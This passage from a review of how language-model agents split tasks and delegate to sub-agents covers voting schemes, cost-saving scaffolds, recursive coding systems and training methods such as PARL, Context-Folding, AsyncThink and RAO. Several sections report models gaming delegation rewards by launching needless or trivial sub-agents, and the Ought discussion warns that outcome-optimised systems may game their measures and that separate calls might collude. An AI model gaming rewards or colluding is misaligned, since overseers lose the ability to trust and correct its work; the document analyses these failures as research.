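An obvious objection is that people supplied the decomposition. The prompt describes a known procedure, which alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that does not involve it. A few lines of ordinary code could carry it out. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, and explain that they wanted to test how well models execute a plan separately from how well they devise one. They add that models not given a procedure most often suggest this one.

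The steps are also unusually uniform. Every call applies the same rule to a new position, so a single value of *p* describes nearly all of them. In a software project, one step may be trivial and the next beyond the model's ability, and often nobody can list the steps in advance. Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, which is easy for moves but harder for code, because two correct versions of a function are rarely identical.

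The arithmetic also assumes that errors are independent, so that a mistake in one call does not make the same mistake more likely in the next. This held in a trial of 10,000 randomly chosen moves, where two separate runs never failed on the same move. But in the full run, move 10,241 took 18 votes. In the wrong answers printed in the paper, the model treated disk 14, at the bottom of a stack, as the top disk. The right move eventually won, but if a model makes the same mistake on a step more than half the time, voting lowers the chance of a right answer. With *p* = 0.4, the right answer wins 23% of the time at *k* = 3 and less than 2% at *k* = 10. Discarding suspicious answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two calls were both wrong. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that rewording the prompt between calls might also help.

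In a smaller experiment, the model also chose the splits. GPT-4.1-mini proposed ways to divide a multiplication into two simpler problems, voted on the proposals, solved the parts in the same way and voted again on the combined answer. With enough votes, it solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. So voting can guard against errors in splitting a problem as well as in the steps, at least when the problem has a textbook decomposition.

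### Cost and interchangeable parts

*Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) uses delegation to save money. In its scaffold, which extends Claude Code, an expensive frontier model leads every task and delegates supporting work to a small model on the user's own hardware. In coding, the small model finds the relevant code, reproduces bugs and runs tests. The frontier model reads its reports, makes the main changes and produces the final answer. Gu and Lin trained neither model.

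When GPT-6.1 Sol delegated routine work to the smaller open model Qwen3.8-27B, the frontier model's cost fell by 67% on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, and by 59% on 694 search questions. The number of successes did not change (29 of 50 tasks and 663 of 694 questions). Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a small loss in coding, but the search result is firmer. These savings exclude the cost of running Qwen, which at market prices would reduce the DeepSWE saving to 62%. The median time for a DeepSWE task also rose from 25 minutes to 38.

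The baseline here was not a single agent. Claude Code has its own sub-agents, and GPT-6.1 Sol used them on 98% of DeepSWE tasks, with each sub-agent running on the same expensive model. The experiment therefore tests which model should do the delegated work and what instructions the leading model needs. Gu and Lin's instruction tells it to delegate investigation and testing, write the code changes itself, ask for reports of at most 150 words, and verify any fact before a fix depends on it. They tested the effect on the same 50 DeepSWE tasks, with costs relative to GPT-6.1 Sol running its own sub-agents without the instruction:

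| Model running the sub-agents | Solved without instruction | Frontier cost | Solved with instruction | Frontier cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 | 100% | 34 | 60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 | 55% | 29 | 33% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 22 | 51% | 30 | 34% |

The last row is the best evidence for guiding the decomposition by hand. MiniCPM5-2B is small enough to run on a laptop and solved none of 30 DeepSWE tasks by itself. When GPT-6.1 Sol chose what to delegate to it without guidance, the pair solved seven fewer tasks than Sol alone. A few sentences of guidance on what to delegate removed that loss. With Qwen, the guidance also accounts for about three fifths of the saving, and the cheaper sub-agents account for the rest.

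Because Gu and Lin trained nothing, they could replace the leading model and keep everything else. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the leading model, the system solved 38 tasks on average, compared with 34 for Opus alone, but the frontier cost fell only to 69%. Opus plans before it edits and takes 18 turns on a task where Sol takes 84, so it has less routine work to delegate. The scaffold still runs when the leading model is replaced, but how much it saves depends on how that model approaches a task.

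The saving also depends on the length of the task. When Sol alone needed fewer than 25 calls, delegation reduced the cost only to about 60% of what Sol cost alone, and it raised the cost of 11% of these tasks. When Sol alone needed more than 200 calls, the cost fell to about a quarter. However, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of small open models in coding work, found that the frontier model was cheapest per verified success when it worked directly, in all five categories of structured tasks. In one comparison, delegation raised the frontier cost from 12.9 to 18.6 cents and the time from 27 to 126 seconds. The frontier model spent more tokens on specifying the work, reviewing it and recovering from failures than it saved by not doing the work itself. A task that takes a frontier model half a minute leaves little to delegate, so this result is compatible with Gu and Lin's savings on long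 tasks.

### Projects that outlast any one agent

Large software projects take far more work than fits in one agent's context. *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoX Genesis, a system that deals with this by keeping everything that has to last in the project's files. Each agent starts from the latest accepted version of the code and is responsible for one directory. Manager agents divide an objective among subdirectories, write down what each part must provide to the others, and start sub-agents. Executor agents write and test code in separate copies of the project. The parent agent reviews each change and accepts it, rejects it or asks for improvements. An agent's conversation disappears when it finishes, so later agents learn the state of the project from its code, tests and written descriptions.

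Starting with no compiler code, Genesis built a C compiler in 123 hours using DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model. The run consisted of 1,019 agent episodes, reached a recursion depth of five and cost $44.38 in tokens. The final repository had 248,989 lines, 219,676 of them in Rust. The compiler passed all 220 cases in a standard C test suite and compiled the database program SQLite. It also passed 93 of 100 randomly generated test programs, up from 61 in an earlier version. The other seven timed out under the established compiler Clang as well. About 92% of the agents whose history the researchers could reconstruct made changes that remained in the project's accepted history.

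The design also let Huang and colleagues change models during a project. They had DeepSeek V4 Flash continue another compiler that Genesis had built with GLM 5.2. The new agents received the repository and a short prompt but none of the earlier conversations, and they extended the compiler and its tests. Genesis also rewrote parts of MESA, a Fortran package for simulating stars, in Rust for $10.64. The new version agreed closely with the original on six numerical workloads.

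People left more of the decomposition to the model here than in MAKER. They gave Genesis a specification but no directory layout, so the agents decided how to divide the compiler. But people still wrote the specification, chose the outside tests, limited the depth and number of turns, and started the second phase of the run. C also has a precise published standard and ready-made tests, which most projects lack.

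The main gap is that Huang and colleagues did not compare recursive delegation with a flat team or a succession of single agents working on the same files, although they plan to. They also ran each project only once. The compiler is good evidence that a cheap fixed model can sustain a project of this size, but the tests and reviews may have contributed as much as the recursion.

### Improving the scaffold instead of the model

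Automatic search can improve a scaffold from experience, as training can improve a model. The search by Lee and colleagues relies heavily on the logs of earlier runs. In text classification, the median candidate scaffold reached 34.6% when the coding agent writing new scaffolds saw only the code and scores of earlier ones. Adding summaries of the runs raised the median only to 34.9%, while full logs raised it to 50.0%.

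The results carry over to new tasks, though with smaller gains. The 7.7-point lead over the best hand-designed scaffold averages a gain of 16 points in predicting criminal charges, a gain of 9 in predicting diseases, and a loss of 2 in a chemistry task. On nine data sets not used in the search, the same scaffold averaged 73.1%, only 2.9 points above the hand-designed one. In olympiad-level mathematics, Lee and colleagues searched for a better way to look up similar solved problems. The resulting scaffold raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which were not used in the search. Ordinary keyword lookup already provided 3.4 of those points.

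Their third result is weaker evidence about new tasks, because the researchers used the same 89 tasks for both the search and the final score. On these tasks, which make up the computer-terminal benchmark TerminalBench-2, the search improved on the hand-built scaffold it started from by 1.7 points with Claude Opus 4.6 (76.4% against 74.7%), a difference of one or two tasks. The researchers treated the benchmark as a problem to solve and checked the code for answers copied from particular tasks. The classification and mathematics results are only indirect evidence about splitting tasks, because there the search mainly improved what the model sees.

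Some weaknesses are hard to fix from outside the model. Kim and colleagues tested scaffold search and weight training separately on small open models. On questions that require looking things up in Wikipedia, scaffold search matched the best result from training while using less than 6% as many runs, not counting the computation used to write new scaffolds. On competition mathematics, scaffold search scored 0.42%, compared with 15.42% for training. The untrained 2-billion-parameter model reached its output limit on 96% of the problems. Training reduced that to 31% by teaching it to write shorter answers. The search tried scaffolds with length caps, turn limits and a final step to recover an answer, but these could not overcome the model's tendency to write long answers. Kim and colleagues recommend a short scaffold search to find out whether extensive training is necessary.

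DOLORES, the agent in *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026), learns how to split tasks from worked examples in its prompt. For each benchmark, the researchers invented two or three typical tasks, described how they would solve them, and turned the descriptions into five to ten short code examples. In these examples, code does the counting and comparing, single model calls make small judgements, and recursive calls handle any parts that are still too large. The model splits each new task in the same way and can adjust its plan as results come in.

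The researchers tested three open models on four benchmarks of multi-step questions, long documents and web research. DOLORES outperformed four other scaffolds, including the RLM, in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Its average relative improvement over the strongest competitor was 24.8%, but many of the scores are low. With Qwen3-32B, for example, DOLORES scored 0.369 out of 1 on questions about a fictional world, compared with 0.252 for the next best scaffold.

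DOLORES also used 12.9 times as many tokens on average. To test whether the extra tokens explained the gain, the researchers had the strongest competitor on each benchmark answer repeatedly, using a similar number of tokens, and took a majority vote. This changed the competitor's score by at most 0.024, and DOLORES stayed ahead on all four benchmarks. The researchers ran this check only with Qwen3-32B, but many comparisons of scaffolds lack this kind of control.

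The gain depends on the examples. Without them, Qwen3-32B's scores fell by an average of 70%, and they fell slightly further when written principles of decomposition replaced the examples. For a field that requires very different decompositions, someone who knows both DOLORES's notation and what language models can do must write new examples. Scaffold search has a similar limitation, because a new kind of task may require new data and another search. Stronger models may have less need for human examples, since GPT-5.2 improved on LongCoT-mini with tips that another model had written.

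### Decompositions that people can read

People can check a written decomposition part by part, because each part has a stated purpose, an input and an output. Ought (2022), a non-profit research organisation, made this central to its case for supervising process rather than outcomes. In a process-based system, people can understand how the task breaks down and they supervise the individual steps of reasoning, whereas developers of an outcome-based system optimise it end to end and supervise only the final result. For instance, an outcome-based business adviser would learn from later returns which decisions had worked, while a process-based one would imitate decisions that look good beforehand to a person with tools for evaluating them thoroughly.

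Ought gives a short-term and a long-term reason for supervising a system's steps rather than its outcomes. In the short term, this allows machine learning to help with tasks that provide no outcomes to learn from, such as long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research. In the long term, a system optimised for a measured outcome may game the measure, possibly with catastrophic results. Supervising the steps lets people object to a method even when the final score looks good.

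Very small steps may strengthen the safety argument. Meyerson and colleagues point out that when each call receives little information and does little, developers can isolate and audit it more easily, and separate calls have less opportunity to collude. A scaffold's faults are also easier to find than a model's. According to Lee and colleagues, overfitting to test tasks is visible in a scaffold's code, for example as a hard-coded list of answers, but hidden in a model's weights.

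Nobody will read three million model calls, so people can check only the procedure and a sample of the calls, and automatic tests have to cover the rest. Each call also still comes from a model whose internal workings are opaque. A commenter on Ought's post objected that people have limited time for supervision and might do better to spend it specifying outcomes than improving complicated modular processes.

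Trained delegation also produces readable messages. In Gandhi and colleagues' model, for example, an inspector can follow the goals and answers down the execution tree. It is harder to find out why the model split a task at a particular point or trusted a particular answer, because no one wrote a rule for it. Training that rewards only the final result may also reinforce choices whose reasons appear in none of the messages.

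Ought's argument counts against that kind of reward, but not against training in general. Ought's process-based business adviser is trained to imitate decisions that people approved. Developers could likewise train a model on decompositions that people had read and approved. The model would no longer be fixed, but people would still supervise how it splits a task.

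## How are models taught to delegate one level down?

The simplest systems for trained delegation stop at recursion depth 1, so only the root agent can delegate. Developers can teach the root agent by example, train it on rewards while the sub-agents stay fixed, or train the root agent and the sub-agents together.

### Imitating a stronger root agent

Zhang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to make Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a better root agent for their RLM scaffold, and called the result RLM-Qwen3-8B. They reasoned that a sub-agent at depth 1 only has to answer an ordinary question about a piece of text, which the model can already do. So they trained only the unfamiliar skills, which are working with the interpreter and judging when a sub-call is worthwhile.

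The training examples came from Qwen3-Coder-480B, which is 60 times the size of Qwen3-8B. The larger model acted as root agent on 750 English tasks from LongBenchPro, a long-context benchmark unrelated to the four tasks in the paper's main comparison, while Qwen3-8B answered its sub-calls. Zhang and colleagues ran each task three times and removed runs that scored zero or ended after one turn, which left 1,072 of the 2,250 runs. Each of the root agent's turns became one training example, with the history so far as the input and the agent's next output as the target. They dropped turns with more than about 100,000 characters because Qwen3-8B's context window holds about 32,000 tokens.

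The teacher model misused the command for returning an answer in 16% of turns and the command for returning a variable in 13%. A program corrected these mistakes before training so that the student would not learn them, which made the student much better.

Training took 48 hours of computing on an H100, a data-centre chip. In the same scaffold, RLM-Qwen3-8B outscored the untrained Qwen3-8B on all four tasks from the main comparison, with a median gain of 28.3%. This gain is relative if Zhang and colleagues calculated it like their other percentages, where a rise from 36.0 to 48.0 counts as 33.3%. It would then lift a score of 20 to about 26. The trained model was also more than three times as fast, because it made better decisions and fewer mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also say that its scores approach those of GPT-5 called directly on three long-context tasks, but those direct calls were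 a weak baseline.

A student model trained by imitation may learn methods that work only for its teacher. A large coding model, for example, can write a long script in one turn and repair it if it fails. A small model that copies this habit will make errors the teacher never made and reach situations that its training examples don't cover. Zhang and colleagues avoided part of the problem by having Qwen3-8B answer the sub-calls in the teacher's runs, so a decomposition was more likely to pass the filter if the small model could handle the pieces. But those runs can't teach the student to plan around its own weaker code. The filter also kept any run of several turns that scored above zero, however wasteful its decomposition. A model can learn which decompositions suit it by training on its own attempts, and Zhang and colleagues expect that getting the most out of the method will require such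 training on a much larger scale.

### Training the root agent with fixed sub-agents

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, trained a root agent, a model with about a trillion weights, on its own attempts. The company's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), calls the method parallel-agent reinforcement learning (PARL). The root agent can create sub-agents, give them specialised roles and run them at the same time, which Moonshot calls Agent Swarm. In an example from Kimi, a user asks for the top three YouTube creators in each of 100 niche areas. The root agent first researches and defines the areas, then starts 100 sub-agents to search them in parallel.

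PARL updates only the root agent. The sub-agents run on a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, and their weights stay fixed. Moonshot gives two reasons for not training the sub-agents. First, the final result doesn't show which sub-agents did well, so training them all on it would reinforce some bad work and discourage some good work. Second, a root agent has more trouble learning to manage sub-agents that keep changing. With fixed sub-agents, the root agent treats their reports much like search results. Moonshot also saves computation by starting with small sub-agents and moving to larger ones later.

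The reward has three terms:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures how well the system did the whole task. The first, r_parallel, rewards the root agent for starting sub-agents. It guards against "serial collapse", in which the root agent does everything itself and stops exploring delegation. Alone, this bonus would encourage "spurious parallelism", in which the root agent starts many sub-agents without dividing the task meaningfully, so the middle term, r_finish, rewards the share of subtasks that the sub-agents complete. The root agent could still earn both bonuses by handing out trivial work, but Moonshot gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, until only task performance counts.

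Moonshot also limits the length of a run by its "critical steps", the steps on the longest path through it. A run consists of stages *t*. In each one, the root agent takes some steps of its own and may start a group of sub-agents *i*:

critical steps = Σ_t ( S_main(t) + max_i S_sub,i(t) )

Suppose the root agent uses one step to start three sub-agents, which take 9, 12 and 20 steps. The system has taken 42 steps, but only 21 count. If the root agent instead splits the longest subtask into two ten-step halves, the count falls to 13. Adding a sub-agent for a pointless five-step subtask does not lower the count. The limit thus favours even splits but ignores total computation, so a hundred sub-agents taking 20 steps each count the same as one.

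Moonshot created training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits, such as searching many independent sources or downloading large numbers of files. The prompts did not tell the model to work in parallel. The model's accuracy and its use of parallel sub-agents both rose during training.

The report compares the finished model with and without the swarm on three benchmarks. BrowseComp asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, WideSearch requires collecting many items from different sources, and Moonshot designed its own Swarm Bench to reward parallel work. Scores are percentages:

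| Benchmark | K2.5 as a single agent | K2.5 with the swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Swarm Bench | 41.6 | 58.3 |

The 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp overstates the benefit of delegation, because most of it is available without sub-agents. K2.5 scored 74.9% as a single agent, 3.5 points below the swarm, when the scaffold discarded old history as the context window filled up.

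The evidence on speed is stronger. On WideSearch, the swarm reached a target score of 30% three times as fast as the single agent, and 70% four and a half times as fast. The single agent's running time roughly quadrupled between those targets, while the swarm's stayed fairly low.

These comparisons do not hold total computation equal. They also test the trained model both with and without the swarm, so they measure what the swarm adds but do not show how well the model would have managed the same swarm without PARL.

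### What Moonshot discloses about later models

Moonshot kept the design for its next model, K2.6. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm*, a help page, describes it as "Freeze the Players, Train Only the Coach" and lists the same three kinds of reward. The maximum number of sub-agents rose from 100 to 300, and the maximum number of steps from 1,500 to 4,000. According to Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, the idea came from an employee who was a hundred lines into the if-else code for an automation project when she realised she was writing a multi-agent system by hand.

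Less public information is available about the training of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that Moonshot released in July 2026. In the launch announcement, Kimi presents an analysis of 391 gravitational-wave events by more than 20 sub-agents working at once, but does not say whether K3's training involved sub-agents. The abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), highlights reinforcement learning in the later stages of training. Kimi's help page *Agent Swarm* gives a more direct hint, since it offers a "K3 Swarm" option and names PARL as the swarm's training method. But the page also repeats the 3 to 4.5-fold saving reported for K2.5, so Moonshot may have reused text about an earlier model, which makes the page weak evidence about K3's own training.

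K3 also shows that a swarm's advantage can be short-lived. With a million-token context window and no context management, it scored 90.4% on BrowseComp, 12 points more than K2.5 did with its swarm. The models also differ in size and training, so the longer window may explain only part of the gap.

Moonshot still discloses more about K2.5 and K2.6 than Gandhi and colleagues could record for Claude Code and Codex.

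### Training both sides: Context-Folding

A fixed sub-agent never learns to write more useful reports. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one model to give the instructions, do the subtask and report back. The agent calls a function named `branch` with a description of the subtask and detailed instructions, then works on the subtask in a temporary side thread. When it finishes, it calls `return` with a message. The scaffold then "folds" the branch by removing its intermediate steps from the context, and the main thread continues with only the message.

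A branch starts with the main thread's history, unlike the sub-agents described so far. Its instructions can therefore be shorter, and the system can reuse computation cached for that history. In the main experiments, only one branch runs at a time, and a branch can't open another.

The researchers, most of them from ByteDance, trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, on 680 BrowseComp-Plus questions and 740 programming tasks. They used a context window of 32,768 tokens and up to ten branches. They tested the model on 150 other BrowseComp-Plus questions and on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues to fix.

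A run earns a reward *R* of 1 for success and 0 for failure. With this reward alone, the agent developed two bad habits. It did lengthy work in the main thread until it had used up the available space, and it often stayed in a branch after finishing the subtask, carrying on with the rest of the task there. Sun and colleagues therefore added a penalty *Q* for particular tokens:

- −1 for tokens in the main thread once it fills more than half the context window, except in turns that open a branch
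- −0.2 for all tokens in a branch that goes beyond its assigned subtask, as judged by a small model, GPT-5-nano
- −1 for tokens in a turn with a failed tool call

The training program compares eight attempts at each task. It makes a token more probable if the following value is positive and less probable if it is negative:

A = (clip(R + Q, 0, 1) − mean(R)) / std(R)

"Clip" means that a sum below 0 counts as 0 and a sum above 1 counts as 1. Suppose four of the eight attempts succeed, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. An ordinary token in a successful attempt gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and a token in a branch that strayed from its subtask gets +0.6. A token in an overfull main thread gets −1, as if the attempt had failed. In failed attempts, every token gets −1 with or without a penalty, because the clipped reward cannot go below 0. The penalties therefore matter only in successful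 attempts, where they discourage the model from repeating the badly organised parts.

Sun and colleagues also trained agents that do not fold, using the same model and data. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Agent | BrowseComp-Plus, untrained | Trained | SWE-Bench Verified, untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, 32K window | 28.6 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 48.0 |
| Single agent, 327K window | 47.8 | 54.0 | 55.2 | 57.4 |
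| Agent that summarises its history | 38.6 | 52.7 | 48.8 | 55.0 |
| Folding agent, outcome reward only | 42.0 | 56.7 | 49.2 | 56.4 |
| Folding agent, with penalties | 42.0 | 62.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |

Before training, the folding agent did worse than a single agent with a long context window. After training with penalties, it led by eight points on the research questions. On the programming tasks it led by 0.6 points, or three tasks out of 500, which is too small to mean much.

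Training with the outcome reward alone raised the folding agent's scores but made its delegation worse. On the research questions, the share of runs that finished within the context limit fell from 80.6% to 73.8%, and the average main thread grew from about 12,000 tokens to 22,000. Adding the penalties raised the share of finished runs to 93.5% and cut the main thread to about 8,000 tokens.

Some of the folding agent's lead may come from making more tool calls. After training with penalties, it made 19.2 calls per research question, compared with 10.2 for the trained single agent with the long window. Folding leaves room for the extra calls, but the lead might be smaller if both agents used the same amount of computation. However, a version that could run branches in parallel read 110 web pages instead of 80 and scored about the same (61.3%), possibly because each search in these questions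 depends on earlier findings.

Training both sides also brings back the instability that Moonshot avoided. Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *FoldAct*, point out that a summary determines what the agent sees in later turns. As training changes how the model writes summaries, it also changes the inputs the model must learn to act on, which breaks an assumption of standard reinforcement learning. To address this, they compute separate training signals for summaries and other actions, and add a term for consistency with the full history. They also train on selected segments of each run, and report a 5.19-fold speed-up.

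### Learning when to fork and join

*The Era of Agentic Organization* (Chi, Dong and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft Research, applies trained delegation to reasoning without outside tools. Its method, AsyncThink, adds two actions that the model writes as text. "Fork" gives a sub-agent a question, and the root agent keeps thinking while the sub-agent works. "Join" requests the answer, and the root agent waits if the sub-agent has not finished. The same model, Qwen3-4B, is both the root agent and the sub-agents.

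Training starts with imitation of example runs written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o nearly always used one of two patterns: one sub-agent at a time, or all the forks followed by all the joins. To get more varied examples, the researchers put randomly chosen sequences of forks and joins into its prompts. They checked the examples for correct format, because this stage was only meant to teach the notation. Afterward, the model found none of the required solutions in an arithmetic puzzle and scored 3.6% on AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems.

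Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers and adds a bonus for keeping several instances busy at once. The bonus is capped, so the model can't keep gaining by creating more parallel work. Runs with format errors get a fixed penalty instead. The root agent and its sub-agents all receive the same credit for a run, an arrangement Moonshot rejected. Sharing credit probably does less harm here, with at most three short-lived sub-agents at a time, than it would with a hundred.

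The puzzle is to reach a target number by arithmetic in four different ways. AsyncThink found all four in 89.0% of cases, compared with 68.6% for a single chain of reasoning and 70.5% for two independent chains combined. In competition mathematics, the main benefit was speed. AsyncThink scored about the same as a majority vote over four independent chains (38.7% for both on AIME-24, and 73.3% against 72.8% on AMC-23), but its longest path was about 28% shorter on both sets. Each sub-agent could write only 512 tokens and each baseline chain about 2,000, so these results may not hold for models that reason at much greater length.

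Chi and colleagues also removed parts of the training to see what each contributed. Without the imitation stage, the puzzle score fell to 64.8%. The model still learned to fork, but its root agent and sub-agents never worked at the same time, a failure much like the serial collapse Moonshot describes. Without the bonus for parallel work, the score fell to 85.3% and the longest path grew by 38%.

These results fit those of Sun and colleagues, who also found that rewarding only the outcome taught poor delegation. A likely reason is that a model that delegates badly at first often does better by working alone, so it has little chance to learn what good delegation can achieve. Examples, bonuses and penalties can help it through this early period, but designers must then decide in advance what good delegation looks like.

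### What each method leaves unlearned

RLM-Qwen3-8B was trained on another model's decisions, so it never learned from the consequences of its own. K2.5's root agent does learn from consequences, but its sub-agents are not trained to report the information it needs. The root agent is also trained with sub-agents from an older checkpoint, so it may split tasks more finely than necessary if it is later given more capable ones.

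Context-Folding and AsyncThink train the instructions and the reports together, but they assign credit crudely. If one sub-agent does its part correctly and another makes the final answer wrong, AsyncThink makes the work of both less likely. Context-Folding has the same problem in failed runs, because its penalties have no effect there.

Sub-agents in all four systems also cannot divide their own work. If a subtask turns out to be too large, the sub-agent must either attempt all of it or return an incomplete result, and the root agent has to detect the problem and split the subtask itself. Sun and colleagues suggest nested folds as future work, and Chi and colleagues suggest letting a sub-agent fork sub-agents of its own.

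## How is one model trained at every level of a delegation tree?

Gandhi and colleagues criticize systems such as ADaPT, THREAD and ReDel for treating recursion mainly as an "inference-time scaffold around a fixed model". Their method, Recursive Agent Optimization (RAO), trains the model inside the scaffold. Any agent in the execution tree may start sub-agents, up to a depth limit, so a sub-agent can split its subtask again if it is too large. RAO uses the work of every agent to update one shared set of weights.

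Hierarchical reinforcement learning has long trained systems to set and pursue subgoals, but usually with fixed types of subtasks or separate models for the upper and lower levels. In RAO, a single language model invents the subtasks, solves them and combines the results.

### One function for every agent

The `launch_subagent` function is asynchronous, so an agent's code can start several sub-agents and wait for all of them. If one subtask needs the answer to another, the code waits for that answer before it starts the dependent sub-agent. A sub-agent can return any type of Python value, so an agent that needs the last two spells in a transcript, for instance, can ask for a list in a format its code can read directly.

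A parent agent passes different inputs to its sub-agents depending on the task. In the crafting game, these include item counts and a step budget. In web research, the parent passes only a written goal. For a long transcript, it passes a goal and a slice of the text, which the scaffold stores as a variable in the sub-agent's interpreter.

### How each agent gets its score

Instead of giving every agent in a run the same credit, as AsyncThink does, RAO scores each agent on its own task. For an agent with task *X*, the reward is

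R(X) = s(X) + λ · (1/|C(X)|) · Σ_{c ∈ C(X)} s(c)

Here s(X) is 1 if the agent did its task and 0 if it did not, and C(X) is the set of subtasks it gave to its sub-agents. The second term is a delegation bonus, equal to a constant λ times the share of those subtasks that succeeded. Suppose λ is 0.4 and an agent fails at its own task, but three of its four sub-agents succeed. It gets 0 + 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.3. If it had succeeded, it would have got 1.3. An agent that does not delegate gets no bonus.

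In the crafting game, a program can check whether an agent made the items it was asked for. No answer key exists for the subtasks a model invents while it reads a transcript or searches the web, so GPT-5-mini judges those. Training can require many calls to a judge, about 148,000 when Lyu and colleagues used RAO to train a model in a cooking game.

The training program then compares each reward with a baseline. The model attempts every task eight times, which produces eight trees. For any agent in one tree, the baseline *b* is the average reward of the root agents in the other seven, and the training signal is

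A = R(X) − b

If λ is 0 and three of the other seven root agents succeeded, *b* is 3/7, or 0.43. An agent in this tree that did its task gets +0.57 and one that failed gets −0.43, whether or not the root agent succeeded. Training therefore reinforces what a sub-agent did to make its planks correctly, even if the root agent then wastes them.

The ideal baseline for a sub-agent would come from other attempts at the same subtask, but the model invents different subtasks in every tree. Gandhi and colleagues prove that the root rewards are an unbiased substitute. A sub-agent cannot affect the other seven trees, so subtracting their average reward does not change the direction of the update on average. The root rewards can still be a poor baseline, because subtasks are usually easier than the task they come from. If the other seven root agents all fail, *b* is 0. Sub-agents that succeed then get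 +1, which teaches the model to repeat what they did, while those that fail get 0, which gives it no signal to avoid their mistakes.

The method also weights agents by depth. A tree often has many more agents near the bottom than at the top, so the model would otherwise learn mostly from small subtasks. If there are *N* agents in total, *N_d* of them at depth *d*, and the deepest level is *D*, each agent at depth *d* gets the weight

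w_d = N / ((D + 1) · N_d)

Suppose the eight trees contain 8 root agents, 24 sub-agents at depth 1 and 32 at depth 2. Then *N* is 64 and there are three levels, so each agent's weight is 64/(3 × 8) = 2.67 at the root, 64/(3 × 24) = 0.89 at depth 1 and 64/(3 × 32) = 0.67 at depth 2. Each level has a third of the total weight, whereas the root agents would have had an eighth without the correction. The weights still add up to 64, so the overall size of the update stays the same.

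Scoring every agent also lets the model learn when the whole task is too hard for it. If only the root agent's result counted and all eight attempts failed, the model would learn nothing from that task. With RAO, it can still learn from the sub-agents that made a simple ingredient correctly. *Recursive Agent Optimization (RAO)*, the project's web page by Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, describes this as a natural curriculum that the agent generates for itself.

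### Rewarding delegation without rewarding busywork

The delegation bonus gives an agent some credit for a good split even when it fails to finish the task. Gandhi and colleagues tried the simplest version, which adds a fixed bonus (λ = 0.4) for each successful sub-agent. The model learned to launch many sub-agents on easy, unnecessary subtasks, because three successes gave a bonus of 1.2, more than the reward of 1 for completing its own task. The number of sub-agents and the time per training update grew uncontrollably, and the success rate collapsed after about 40 updates. When the bonus depended instead on the share of sub-agents that succeeded, training stayed stable over the same 50 updates.

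The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists this kind of gaming among five recurring failures in such systems. It uses the term "pseudo-parallelism" for what Moonshot called "spurious parallelism" and guarded against when training Kimi K2.5.

Basing the bonus on the share of sub-agents that succeed limits it to 0.4, but still rewards trivial subtasks. An agent that makes a whole bookshelf by itself gets a reward of 1. If it gives the planks to a sub-agent and does everything else, it gets 1.4 for the same result. Trivial subtasks can also make up for failures. An agent whose only sub-agent fails gets no bonus, but if it also delegates three easy subtasks that succeed, it gets a bonus of 0.3.

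With λ at 0.4, success without delegation still earns more than failure with perfect delegation. But training maximises average reward, so an agent may accept a lower success rate to collect the bonus. Suppose an agent solves 90% of its tasks alone. It would earn more by always delegating one easy subtask, even if that lowered its success rate to 51%, because 0.51 + 0.4 is more than 0.9.

Bonuses avoid this problem if they depend only on the change in a "potential", a number assigned to each state the agent can be in. From a given starting point, such bonuses add up to the same amount whatever the agent does, so they cannot change which behaviour is best. Ng and colleagues proved this in 1999, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the theorem. RAO's bonus does not qualify, because it gives 0.4 for one way of finishing the bookshelf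 and nothing for another.

Gandhi and colleagues' test does not show whether the model exploits this weakness, since they tracked how many sub-agents it launched but not whether the tasks needed them. The question matters less for their main results, because they set λ to 0 for the crafting game TextCraft-Synth and the web-research benchmark DeepDive, so the bonus did not contribute to the gains there.

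On those two benchmarks, they encouraged delegation through the prompts. In the crafting prompt, for example, they called delegating intermediate ingredients "highly recommended". Needless delegation was evidently a concern even without a bonus. For web research, they told the judge to fail a sub-agent that kept passing on nearly its whole goal or wasted launches trying to delegate past the depth limit, even if its final answer was correct.

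*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the bonus. It trains a root agent and a layer of sub-agents together and rewards only a correct final answer. By default, the sub-agents share the root agent's training signal. A judge reads each sub-agent's report and its supporting evidence, then labels the report helpful, neutral or harmful. The method withholds the negative signal from helpful reports in failed runs and the positive signal from harmful reports in successful runs. On BrowseComp, this raised accuracy by 2.49 points compared with giving every agent the same credit, and it shortened the longest path through a run by 24.5%.

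The model gets no reward for launching more sub-agents under this scheme. But it also learns nothing from a helpful report in a failed run, whereas RAO would reinforce that report. Wu and colleagues compared their method with shared credit, not with RAO's separate scores, so their result does not show whether their method works better than RAO.

Lyu and colleagues propose giving each delegation in a successful run credit equal to its share of the tree's leaf agents. A trivial subtask gets little credit when it is one of many, but their formula would give it full credit if it were the only one.

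### Crafting tasks harder than the training tasks

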